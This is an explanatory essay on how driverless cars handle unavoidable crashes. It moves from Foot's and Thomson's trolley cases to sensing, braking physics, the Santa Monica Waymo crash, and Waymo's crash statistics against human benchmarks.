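# Driverless cars in unavoidable crashes: how reliable they are, whether they should save the greater number, and who sets the rule

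## The trolley problem and the driverless car

A driverless car is a car whose automated system does all the driving within set limits, so that nobody, on board or elsewhere, has to be ready to take over at once. Such cars carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities, and like other cars they can meet people they have no room to avoid. Suppose one rounds a bend on a city street and five people are standing in its lane, too close for it to stop in time. There is a wall on the left and room to swerve on the right, but one person is standing there. If the car brakes and stays in its lane, it will hit the five. If it swerves, it will hit the one, an uninvolved person, meaning someone who would have been in no danger had the car not changed course. This is a forced choice, a situation in which every manoeuvre open to the car is likely to hurt someone and who gets hurt depends on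 the manoeuvre.

The case is a version of the trolley problem, an old philosophical puzzle, with a car in place of a tram ("trolley" is the American word for a tram). The two philosophers who shaped the puzzle took for granted that five deaths are worse than one. They were puzzled that most people accept one death to prevent five in some situations but recoil from the same exchange in others.

### Foot's tram driver

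Philippa Foot introduced the tram case in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) to test a principle that Catholic writers use. The principle holds that a person may sometimes knowingly cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to aim at that harm, either as a goal or as a means to one. Foot compared two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. In the second, a mob holds five hostages and demands a culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who committed it, and can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed.

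In both cases, one person's death would save five. Foot assumed that people would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the single workman, but that most would be appalled by the judge.

On the Catholic principle, the two cases differ because the driver only foresees a death, while the judge needs one to achieve his aim. Foot wrote that if the man on the narrow track survived by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver would not jump off the tram and kill him with a crowbar. But if the judge's victim proved hard to hang, the judge would have to kill him some other way.

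Foot had once thought this argument conclusive. By 1967 she preferred one that distinguishes negative duties, to refrain from injuring people, from positive duties, to help them. The tram driver will injure somebody whichever track he takes, so two negative duties conflict, and the only rational course is to do the least injury. The judge injures nobody if he refuses. If he acts, he injures someone in order to aid others, and the duty to aid is in general weaker than the duty not to injure. Foot found the same pattern in medicine. Doctors may withhold a scarce drug from a patient who needs the whole supply and give it to five who need a fifth each, because the conflict is only between duties to aid. But they may not kill someone to make a life-saving serum from the body.

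On this account, the car in the opening case resembles the tram. It is already moving and will injure someone whichever way it goes, so it should go where it injures the fewest people. But that conclusion holds only if someone has the same relation to the car as the driver has to the tram, and Judith Jarvis Thomson's variations show how much can depend on who is acting.

### Thomson's bystander and the man on the footbridge

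Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, kept the tracks and the numbers but gave the choice to a passer-by. In her case Bystander at the Switch, the brakes fail, the driver faints, and a passer-by sees a switch that would send the trolley onto a spur where one workman stands. Unlike the driver, the passer-by has no responsibility for the trolley. More importantly, a driver who does nothing drives his trolley into five people and kills them, while a passer-by who does nothing only lets them die. By Foot's reasoning, the passer-by who throws the switch would, like the judge, be inflicting injury to bring aid, and so ought to do nothing. Thomson thought the passer-by may throw the switch. If she was right, the difference between injuring and failing to help cannot be the whole explanation.

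Her other famous case moves the agent onto a footbridge above the line. The trolley is heading for five workmen, and only a very heavy weight in its path will stop it. A fat man is leaning over the railing, and a small push would send him down. Everybody she had asked said that pushing him would be wrong. They said the same of a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy visitor for his organs. (Her "everybody" was the people she had happened to ask, so it is weak evidence about the public at large.)

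Thomson considered and rejected the explanation that pushing the man is wrong because it uses him as a tool. His body stops the trolley, whereas the five would survive even if the workman on the spur had stayed at home. She gave up this explanation after considering a case in which the spur loops back towards the five, and the lone workman is heavy enough to stop the trolley before it reaches them. The bystander now needs the workman to be there, yet Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference.

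Thomson's own explanation in 1985 had two conditions. The agent must take something that already threatens the five and make it threaten the one instead, and must do so by means that do not in themselves violate any right of the one. Throwing the switch meets both conditions, because the workman would have no complaint if the trolley missed him. Pushing a man off a bridge fails the second, because it wrongs him even if he lands unhurt. The surgeon fails the first, because his patients are threatened by organ failure and he does not shift that onto the visitor. Thomson tested the idea with a hospital case. If lethal fumes are already drifting towards a room of five patients, staff may divert them to a room with one. They may not save five by manufacturing a gas whose production sends new fumes into a sixth patient's room.

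She admitted that she did not clearly see why morality should contain such an exemption. The argument for it is that it fits the verdicts. She also held that the bystander may turn the trolley but does not have to, and she suspected that turning it still wrongs the workman, who never volunteered to die.

The opening case seems to meet both of her conditions, since the car is itself the threat and turning a steering system violates nobody's rights. So Foot's account and Thomson's both allow the swerve, but a permission gives an engineer little guidance. A person at a switch may be morally free to act or hold back, but a car's software will either swerve in given circumstances or not, and somebody has to decide which.

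### What changes when software is driving

The people who build a driverless car decide in advance how it should respond to an unavoidable crash. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen wrote in 2009 that driverless systems put machines in the position of making "split-second decisions", a passage quoted in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023). That is accurate for the machine, but its builders can take as long as they like to decide. Nyholm recalls that the philosopher Frances Kamm recognised this in 1996, when she imagined a self-driving ambulance whose makers must program it beforehand either to always put speed to the hospital first, even if that means crashing into pedestrians, or to never do so.

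Most of us forgive a driver who had half a second to react and turned the wrong way, but an engineering team with months to consider the same turn cannot expect quite the same forgiveness. The team also cannot avoid responsibility by writing no rule, because the car will then do whatever its general driving software produces, perhaps brake hard in its lane, and the five or the one will still bear the consequences.

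The people who decide how a driverless car should respond are also away from the scene. Foot's driver and Thomson's bystander can see who is on the track, but an engineer does not know who will be in the road, or in which city, and runs no risk of being in the crash. The passenger does run that risk, but may have had no part in the decision. This makes it hard to set aside the question of who is responsible for the outcome. Nyholm notes that when a student asks about going to jail, philosophy teachers usually say to ignore the matter and concentrate on the right choice. After a real crash, people ask about responsibility immediately.

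Driverless cars in a fleet also share the same software, so a choice built into it applies to every car, whereas a human driver's choice in an emergency affects only one crash. Faults already spread this way. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over a software problem that had led some of them to drive into standing water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Tesla's executives plan to use the same software in the company's two kinds of taxi, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

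A rule for forced choices would spread in the same way, and driverless cars give so many rides that even rare cases are worth settling. Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week earlier in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report. At that rate, a situation that arose once in ten million rides (an invented figure) would come up two or three times a year. A rule that covers all of those cases is more like a public policy than one person's decision at a switch. A bad rule would be in every car, though one software update can fix them all.

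The outcomes of a real crash are also less certain than those in the philosophers' stories. Foot remarked that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die, but she set that uncertainty aside to test her principle, whereas an engineer has to account for it. Nyholm and his colleague Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that programming a car for accidents means working with risk, which is the probability that the car hits a person multiplied by the severity of the harm if it does.

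Swerving towards one person to avoid five can raise the expected number of deaths. Suppose hard braking in lane would reduce each of the five people's risk of death to one in ten, while swerving, which leaves less grip for braking, would give the one person a nine-in-ten risk. The expected number of deaths is then 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for staying in lane and 0.9 for swerving. This is partly why philosophers disagree about how much car designers can learn from trolley cases.

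### Which cars are driverless, and where they run

None of this applies to a car with a human driver in charge, and many cars that people call self-driving have one. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the software steers and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road and stays responsible. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which customers use in their own cars, is a Level 2 system. "Driverless" here means Level 4, at which the system does all the driving within its limits and needs no one to stand by.

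Calling a car self-driving changes who faces the choice in a crash. Nyholm counts the Tesla owner who died in 2016, when his car hit a white truck while in "autopilot" mode, as the first person to die in a self-driving car. But Autopilot was Level 2 on SAE's scale, so the driver still had to watch the road.

A Level 4 car's operating limits, which engineers call its operational design domain, are the roads, areas, weather and speeds in which its makers designed it to work. These limits can be quite narrow. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi, has no steering wheel or pedals, but it runs only in areas Tesla has approved and not late at night, according to International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026). A car without a steering wheel is not necessarily Level 5, the level for a system that can drive wherever a person could.

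Operating limits can also shrink suddenly. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways until the company shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, the Los Angeles Times reported. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market that had them. *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian news report from Сега, lists those markets as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Such a limit matters a good deal for forced choices, because a car that keeps to city streets will seldom face one at freeway speed.

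Waymo has the widest service in the United States. In May 2026, Waymo's *Service areas* listed the Bay Area, Phoenix, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Austin and Atlanta. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 in September. Adding Las Vegas, which the Bulgarian report includes, gives the 15 markets that UA.News reported in December. Waymo plans to open in London, Munich and Singapore. It says its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

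Tesla is smaller but growing fast. It had 42 autonomous vehicles on the Texas register in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Its driverless taxis serve Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Tesla also sells rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, but those cars don't meet the definition of driverless. Drivers control them because California requires it, according to UA.News' *Tesla begins deploying Cybercab robotaxis in Dallas*.

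The reviewer in T3's *I rode in Cybercab and now think Waymo's days could be numbered* noted that Amazon-owned Zoox was carrying invited riders in Austin in November. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide had opened driverless taxi services by 2025.

People with no connection to these companies now share the road with their cars every day, and any of these people could be one of the five, or the one. Does such a car detect what is around it and predict the result of each manoeuvre reliably enough for people to trust it with this judgement? And who should set the rule it follows: the company that writes the software, the passenger, or a public authority accountable to everyone on the street?

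## What the car does in the seconds before a crash

A driverless car works through the same steps many times a second, whether it is following an empty lane or about to hit someone. It senses the street, labels the objects in it, predicts how they will move, plans several possible manoeuvres and scores them. Then it brakes, steers or continues as it was. Errors at each step carry over into the next, so the software compares a swerve with an emergency stop using estimates that may be wrong.

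### From sensors to brakes

Waymo's cars use cameras, lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) and radar (which uses radio waves and also measures speed). None of these can reliably detect a child behind a parked van. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) attributes the gaps in a car's information to the limited range and accuracy of its sensors, to objects that hide other objects, and to latency, the time a computer needs to process a reading. Because of latency, the car's information about the street is always slightly out of date, and at 30 mph the car travels 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second.

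These errors are large enough that engineers have to reproduce them when testing a car in simulation. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, put Waymo's software into computer reconstructions of fatal crashes. They simulated the noise in the sensor readings and set the delay for each part of the software at a length that part exceeds only one time in twenty.

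From the readings, the software picks out objects and gives each a label, such as pedestrian, cyclist or bin, usually with a probability attached. The label determines which movements the software then treats as likely. A pedestrian can turn round within a single step, a cyclist needs several metres, and a bin stays where it is.

Prediction adds more uncertainty. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software estimates a 60% chance that a shape behind a parked van is a person, and a 25% chance that a person there would step out. The chance that somebody will be in the lane is then 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. At 15%, the car can slow down a little with almost no disruption. Half a second later, a foot appears past the bumper and the estimate jumps to 95%, but by then hard braking may not stop the car in time.

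The software also generates a set of trajectories, each a planned path together with the car's speed at every point on it, and scores them. The part of the score that matters in a crash is the expected harm, which in its simplest form adds up the risk to everyone nearby:

H = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

where p₁ and s₁ are the probability and the severity of a collision with person 1 on that trajectory, and so on. Engineers can add weights so that one person's risk counts for more than another's. The full score also covers traffic law, comfort and progress along the route. The brakes and steering carry out only the first moments of the best-scoring trajectory, because by then the car has fresh readings and can score a new set.

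Some companies train one neural network to do several of these steps together. The uncertainty remains, but engineers have a harder time finding out afterwards whether the network misidentified a person as a bin or identified the person correctly but predicted the wrong movement.

Roff thought the most likely mathematical model for the car's decisions was a partially observed Markov decision process. Because the system can't observe the true state of the world with certainty, it assigns a probability to each possible state and updates those probabilities with every observation. It then picks the action with the best expected result over the steps to come. Roff concluded that the trolley problem is a poor guide to driverless cars because a car makes a long series of choices with uncertain results, unlike Foot's tram driver, who makes one choice and knows what will follow.

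Her description of the car is right, but I don't think it disposes of the problem.

A car that makes a series of small decisions still has to decide, by some last moment, whether to swerve to miss the five people in the lane. The series matters because it gives the car many earlier chances to slow down, which the driver in Foot's trolley problem never had.

### Stopping distance

How much those chances are worth depends on the car's speed and on how soon it reacts. A car's stopping distance is

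d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold and a the rate at which they slow it. Take a car at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) that brakes at 7.8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. Once the brakes are on, it needs 11.5 metres. With a delay of 0.3 seconds the total is about 15.5 metres, and with a delay of 1.5 seconds it is about 31.6. The delays are illustrative: 0.3 seconds stands for a quick computer and 1.5 seconds for a surprised human, and neither is a measurement of a particular car or driver.

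If a person is 14 metres ahead, the car with the short delay travels 4 metres before it starts to brake, has 10 left, and hits the person at about 4.9 m/s, or 11 mph. The car with the long delay would travel 20 metres before braking, so it hits the person at the full 30 mph. Because energy rises with the square of speed, the car with the short delay hits with less than a seventh of the other's energy.

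If the person stands 20 metres away, the car that reacts faster stops in time, while the one that reacts more slowly still cannot avoid a collision by braking. So faster reactions reduce both the number of forced choices and the harm in those that remain. Lower speed does the same. At 20 mph, the car with the short delay stops in under 8 metres, before reaching the person 14 metres away.

### Braking or swerving

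Steering seems to offer a way out when there is no room to stop, but a swerve costs braking. Both forces act through the same four patches of rubber, and the tyres can only grip so hard. To a good approximation,

(braking)² + (sideways acceleration)² ≤ (maximum grip)²

If the maximum is 7.8 m/s² and the car uses 6 m/s² to turn, about 5 m/s² is left for braking. If it uses all its grip to turn, it cannot brake.

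The table compares the two manoeuvres under that limit. Moving 2 metres sideways is roughly enough to miss a person standing in front of the middle of the bonnet, and the last column gives the distance a car covers while doing so at full grip. The last two columns leave out the delay.

| Speed | Stopping distance, 0.3 s delay | Stopping distance, 1.5 s delay | Braking alone | Moving 2 m sideways |
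|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 7.8 m | 18.5 m | 5.1 m | 6.4 m |
| 30 mph | 15.5 m | 31.6 m | 11.5 m | 9.6 m |
| 70 mph | 72 m | 110 m | 63 m | 22 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, while swerving distance grows in proportion to speed. On these figures the two distances are equal at about 25 mph, so below that speed a car with room to swerve also has room to stop.

At 30 mph, swerving has a slight advantage in theory. The car with the short delay has 10 metres left when it can act, and a perfect swerve needs 9.6, so it would miss the person, while a braking car would still hit them at about 11 mph. But if the manoeuvre starts a tenth of a second late, the braking car hits the person at about 15 mph, and the swerving car hits them with its front corner at nearly 30. A small error can therefore do much more harm when swerving than when braking.

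A swerving car also needs clear space beside it. After moving 2 metres sideways at full grip, it is still moving sideways at 5.6 m/s and needs about 2 metres more to straighten up. That puts it in the next lane, where there may be a cyclist, or on the pavement. The person in front may also jump the same way. So braking hard in lane is often the best choice at city speeds, even for a car that aims only to minimise harm.

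Waymo's published tests cover only some of these dangers. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company tests its software in emergencies that other road users cause. The paper acknowledges that when a car stops or changes lane to avoid one collision, somebody with no part in the original conflict may run into it. The tests left out this risk because estimating it would mean predicting how other people react.

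On a motorway the comparison changes, because stopping takes much longer. At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old man crossing Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California. The driver told the police that Full Self-Driving was on. The Los Angeles Times headlined its report *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway*, but Full Self-Driving is a driver-supervised system, and under California law the driver remains responsible, as NDTV's *Tesla In Full Self-Driving Mode Hits And Kills Elderly Man* points out.

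The California Highway Patrol based its preliminary account on footage from the car's dashboard camera. The Tesla was travelling at about 70 mph when the man walked out from the right shoulder towards the central divide. The brakes came on and the car veered left, but its right front struck him. A second vehicle then appears to have hit him as he lay in the road.

The car had steered the same way the man was walking. Human drivers often do this when another vehicle crosses their path, according to Scanlon and colleagues. Steering right, behind him, might have worked better, but that depends on how far away he was and what was in the neighbouring lane. The police account in the press includes neither detail. El Balad's Arabic-language report, *وفاة رجل سبعيني في حادث تسلا تثير مخاوف جديدة بشأن القيادة الذاتية*, notes that it is also unclear whether the driver or the software braked and steered.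 Until investigators settle that, the crash is not evidence for or against the software's judgement.

### What a comparison of harms requires

If the car has two manoeuvres left and each would hit someone, then to compare them it needs the speed of each impact, the kind of road user it would hit, and a way to turn those into a probability of injury.

The car measures its own speed very accurately, but its speed at impact is less certain because it depends on tyre grip and whether the other person moves. Cameras and lidar can usually tell a pedestrian from a cyclist or a lorry when the view is clear, but they are less reliable at night or when something hides part of the person.

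For the probability of injury, engineers use injury-risk curves, which researchers fit to records of past crashes. A common form is

probability of serious injury = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + cv))

where v is the impact speed and b and c are numbers fitted separately for each kind of road user. The result is an S-shaped curve, low at walking pace and steep in the middle. "Serious" usually means an injury of at least 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6.

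In a crash between two vehicles, the occupants' risk depends less on impact speed than on how much their own vehicle's speed suddenly changes. Waymo calls this change, known as delta-V, one of the most important predictors of injury in such crashes. It estimates delta-V from its cars' sensor readings and the conservation of momentum. If a car at 30 mph hits a stationary vehicle twice its weight and the two move on together, the car's speed changes by 20 mph and the heavier vehicle's by 10 mph. Before a crash, though, the software can only estimate the other vehicle's weight from its size and type.

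The car can detect even less about who is inside another vehicle. Tinted glass, darkness or a seat back can hide a passenger, and no outside sensor reliably shows who is frail or wearing a seat belt. In their simulations, Scanlon and colleagues assumed one person in every vehicle, in whichever front seat carried the higher risk, partly because details about occupants are hard to obtain. The result is therefore the same for a lone driver as for a family of five. A car may well be able to count five people standing in the open, as in the opening case of the trolley problem, but a rule to save the greater number cannot work properly when some of them are in another car.

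Age is a partial exception, since a child on foot is often recognisable by height. The pedestrian injury-risk curves that Kusano and colleagues used did not account for age, so they adjusted for it by hand. Their test records a serious-injury event when the estimated probability of serious injury reaches 10% for an adult pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist, 5% in a collision between vehicles, and only 1.5% for a child on foot, because a child is more likely to be hit by the lower part of the car. Someone at Waymo had to choose these thresholds, which are used to score the test and do not tell the car whom to protect.

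### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody on board struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger outside the school. The girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane, went round its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost made it across. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. This account comes from the preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

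Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary findings confirm the initial speed of about 17 mph and the braking but give no impact speed, so the figure of under 6 mph is Waymo's own.

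At the braking rate used above, a driver who started to brake only about a quarter of a second after the Waymo did would have hit her at 14 mph instead of 6. The claim therefore depends on an exact estimate of when an attentive person would have reacted, and Waymo's post gives the result without showing the calculation.

A slightly lower approach speed would have mattered just as much. Over a given distance, brakes of a given strength take a fixed amount off the square of the speed. Here they took off at least 17² − 6² = 253, which is the square of about 15.9. So a car that began braking at the same spot from 15 mph would have stopped before it reached her.

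Investigators are now looking into whether 17 mph was too fast. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably over the 15 mph limit moments before the crash. That is plausible but not established, because the car had just turned out of a junction with a stop sign and may still have been speeding up, and the NTSB's findings do not include its speed inside the school zone.

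The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened its own investigation five days after the crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the investigation covers whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to the posted speed limits. On 9 November, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned the investigation but reported no outcome. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its findings in March.

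### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo did not name the model behind its 14 mph figure. The model it had published for such comparisons, NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict), represents a sober driver who is looking at the danger when it appears. No real driver is like that all the time, as Waymo's researchers acknowledge, so NIEON is a harder standard than the average motorist.

In the NIEON model, reaction time is the time it takes for evidence to overturn a driver's expectation. For example, a driver expects an oncoming car to wait before turning left. If the car starts to turn, the driver reacts once enough evidence has built up that it isn't waiting. Analysts mark by hand when the surprising movement begins and ends, and the model's response time rises linearly with the interval between the two. Waymo fitted that line to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes in which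 the drivers had their eyes on the road. Kusano and colleagues shift the line so that NIEON responds faster when the danger involves a pedestrian or cyclist, which makes it harder to beat in those cases.

Once it responds, the modelled human driver brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², or brakes while swerving at up to 6.4 m/s² sideways. Waymo's researchers simulate braking in lane, swerving left and swerving right, and count the one with the best outcome. This favours the modelled driver, since a real driver has to choose without knowing the result.

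Scanlon and colleagues used NIEON to judge how Waymo's software handled real fatal crashes. They started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who would use the work or why. The researchers then excluded crashes involving heavy vehicles, roads with speed limits above 45 mph and places whose layout had changed, which left 72. In 91 simulations of these crashes, they replaced one of the original drivers with Waymo's software.

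In 52 of those runs the software replaced the driver who had set off the crash, and it never repeated that driver's mistake. In the other 39 it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 20 of those 39 collisions without an emergency manoeuvre, and in three others another vehicle hit its car from behind. The remaining 16 were emergencies in which hard braking or steering might help.

Waymo's software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. Both avoided all seven collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and head-on traffic, so they differed only in collisions with vehicles turning left across the car's path. The software did better mainly because it reacted sooner. In three of the six collisions that NIEON did not prevent, the model had not begun to brake or steer before impact.

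These are good results, but a lead of two collisions in 16 is small, and Waymo built the driving software, the simulator and the imaginary human. The choice of crashes also favours the software. Human drivers had a fatal crash in every case, so the sample cannot include a crash that a person would have avoided and Waymo's software would have caused. The researchers considered only the first collision and at most two parties to it. The study therefore measures how well the car avoids hitting the one road user in its way, and it contains no case in which the car must choose between victims.

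The comparison also leaves out the driving that led up to the emergency. NIEON takes over at the speed Waymo's software was already driving. In one Chandler crash, this made the imaginary human do worse than the real one, who had been driving slightly below the speed limit while the software drove at it. If Waymo used NIEON the same way for Santa Monica, its attentive human was also doing 17 mph past the queue of cars, so we can't tell from the 14 mph figure whether a careful person would have been going slower.

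A newer model might help estimate how fast a careful driver would have passed that queue in Santa Monica. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, short for Reference Driver, which simulates how a careful driver keeps revising a judgement about what others will do. It can therefore represent someone who slows down before any danger appears. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method; four of its seven authors work for Waymo and the other three for Delft University of Technology. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers could make the estimate themselves.

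## How often driverless cars crash, compared with people

Simulated crashes show how a car handles emergencies that researchers have selected, while the record on real roads includes every emergency the car met or caused. Crash counts mean little without the number of miles driven. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and another 186 by early October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Its driverless mileage there grew much faster, from about 5 million miles in 2024 to about 62 million in the following eighteen months. Even if all 405 crashes from 2025 and 2026 had happened in those eighteen months, the rate would have dropped from about 14 per million miles to less than 7.

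Part of that drop may come from a change in reporting, because since June 2025 federal rules have no longer required companies to report the most minor crashes. Of the 186 crashes in 2026, more than 80% caused no apparent injury, and in 82 the Waymo was standing still. A useful comparison with human drivers has to focus on crashes serious enough to injure someone.

### Waymo's figures up to June 2026

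By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million), Los Angeles (67 million), Austin (21 million) and Atlanta (9 million). The company compares its crash rate with a benchmark, the rate for human drivers on comparable roads, and counts every crash of a given severity, whoever was at fault.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
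|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag fired in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

The gains vary a good deal by type of crash. The next table compares Waymo's count for each of the main types of injury crash with the number expected from the benchmark over the same distance.

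| Type of injury crash | Predicted for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| One vehicle hitting the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Side-to-side contact | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Knock-on impact after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% fewer |
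| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, mostly because a car has little control over the driver behind it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that the other vehicle ran into the Waymo in 13 of 15 two-vehicle crashes of this type, and the Waymo ran into the other vehicle in two.

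A car that brakes abruptly is more likely to be hit from behind, but braking hard in lane is often the best response to someone in the road. Driverless cars may therefore be avoiding people in front by endangering people behind. The evidence on this is thin but mildly reassuring. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than human-driven cars, though the margin of error just includes no difference. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a single-author preprint that covers all the driverless companies, Jang (2026) found that their cars were not unusually likely to be stationary when hit from behind, although that is only an indirect test for harsh braking.

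### What three serious crashes can show

The rate of 0.01 serious crashes per million miles is based on only about three crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than expected, a reduction of 94.8%, which implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. The city figures imply that two of these happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

Chance has a large effect on a count of three. Rare, independent events roughly follow a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing k events when the long-run average is λ:

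P(k) = λᵏ e^−λ / k!

The 95% interval for the long-run average runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or about 1% to 15% of the 58 predicted. It leaves out averages that would make a count of three too surprising. Three or fewer crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true average were 8.8, as would three or more if it were 0.6. Allowing only for chance, Waymo's cars have between 85% and 99% fewer serious crashes than the benchmark. Waymo also expresses the result as "20x fewer", for which the same interval is about 7 to more than 90 times fewer.

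In March, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over 170 million miles. The figure rose to 94% at about 220 million miles and then to 95%. If the total number of serious crashes had stayed at three as the miles accumulated, the percentages would have been almost exactly the same, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the software improved.

The count could also change. Waymo confirms the severity of each case from police reports, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get a report in time. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports a crash in Los Angeles in July, after the cut-off. Waymo said a car hit a pedestrian, then swerved into the Waymo's lane and struck the Waymo. If the crash qualifies, it will be the first serious one in Waymo's Los Angeles figures. Even six serious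 crashes against 58 would be a reduction of 90%.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

There are larger doubts about the figure of 58, because it depends on an estimate of what human drivers would have done on the same miles. Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.

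Studies comparing Waymo with human drivers count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a crash between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human record, while a crash between a Waymo and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the first figure makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

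The researchers give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymos drive most, which tend to be dense areas with more crashes. They also correct for unreported injury crashes. The federal government estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so they divide the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. They don't make this correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

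Excluding freeways makes the comparison fairer for city streets, but leaves out how the cars perform at freeway speeds. The benchmark also covers all human drivers, including drunk ones. That is useful for estimating what happens when Waymos replace current traffic, but a sober, attentive driver may want a different comparison. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so there is no crash rate for NIEON, its model of an attentive driver. Still, to beat Waymo's figures, careful drivers would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average.

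Weighting by area has the biggest effect. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, and San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts. For the whole San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland, Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27, or about 1.9 after the same correction for unreported crashes. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, their corrected rates almost match Waymo's benchmarks. Using the rate for the city of San Francisco raises Waymo's overall benchmark considerably, but Waymo has a good reason to use it, since its cars drove mainly in the city itself.

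Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a human-driven car always has at least one person in it to injure. In the IIHS sample, about half the Waymos that crashed while driverless had nobody on board. Jang found that, across the driverless companies, someone was injured in 28% of crashes above a minimum severity, compared with 66% for human drivers. When the driverless car had occupants, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes.

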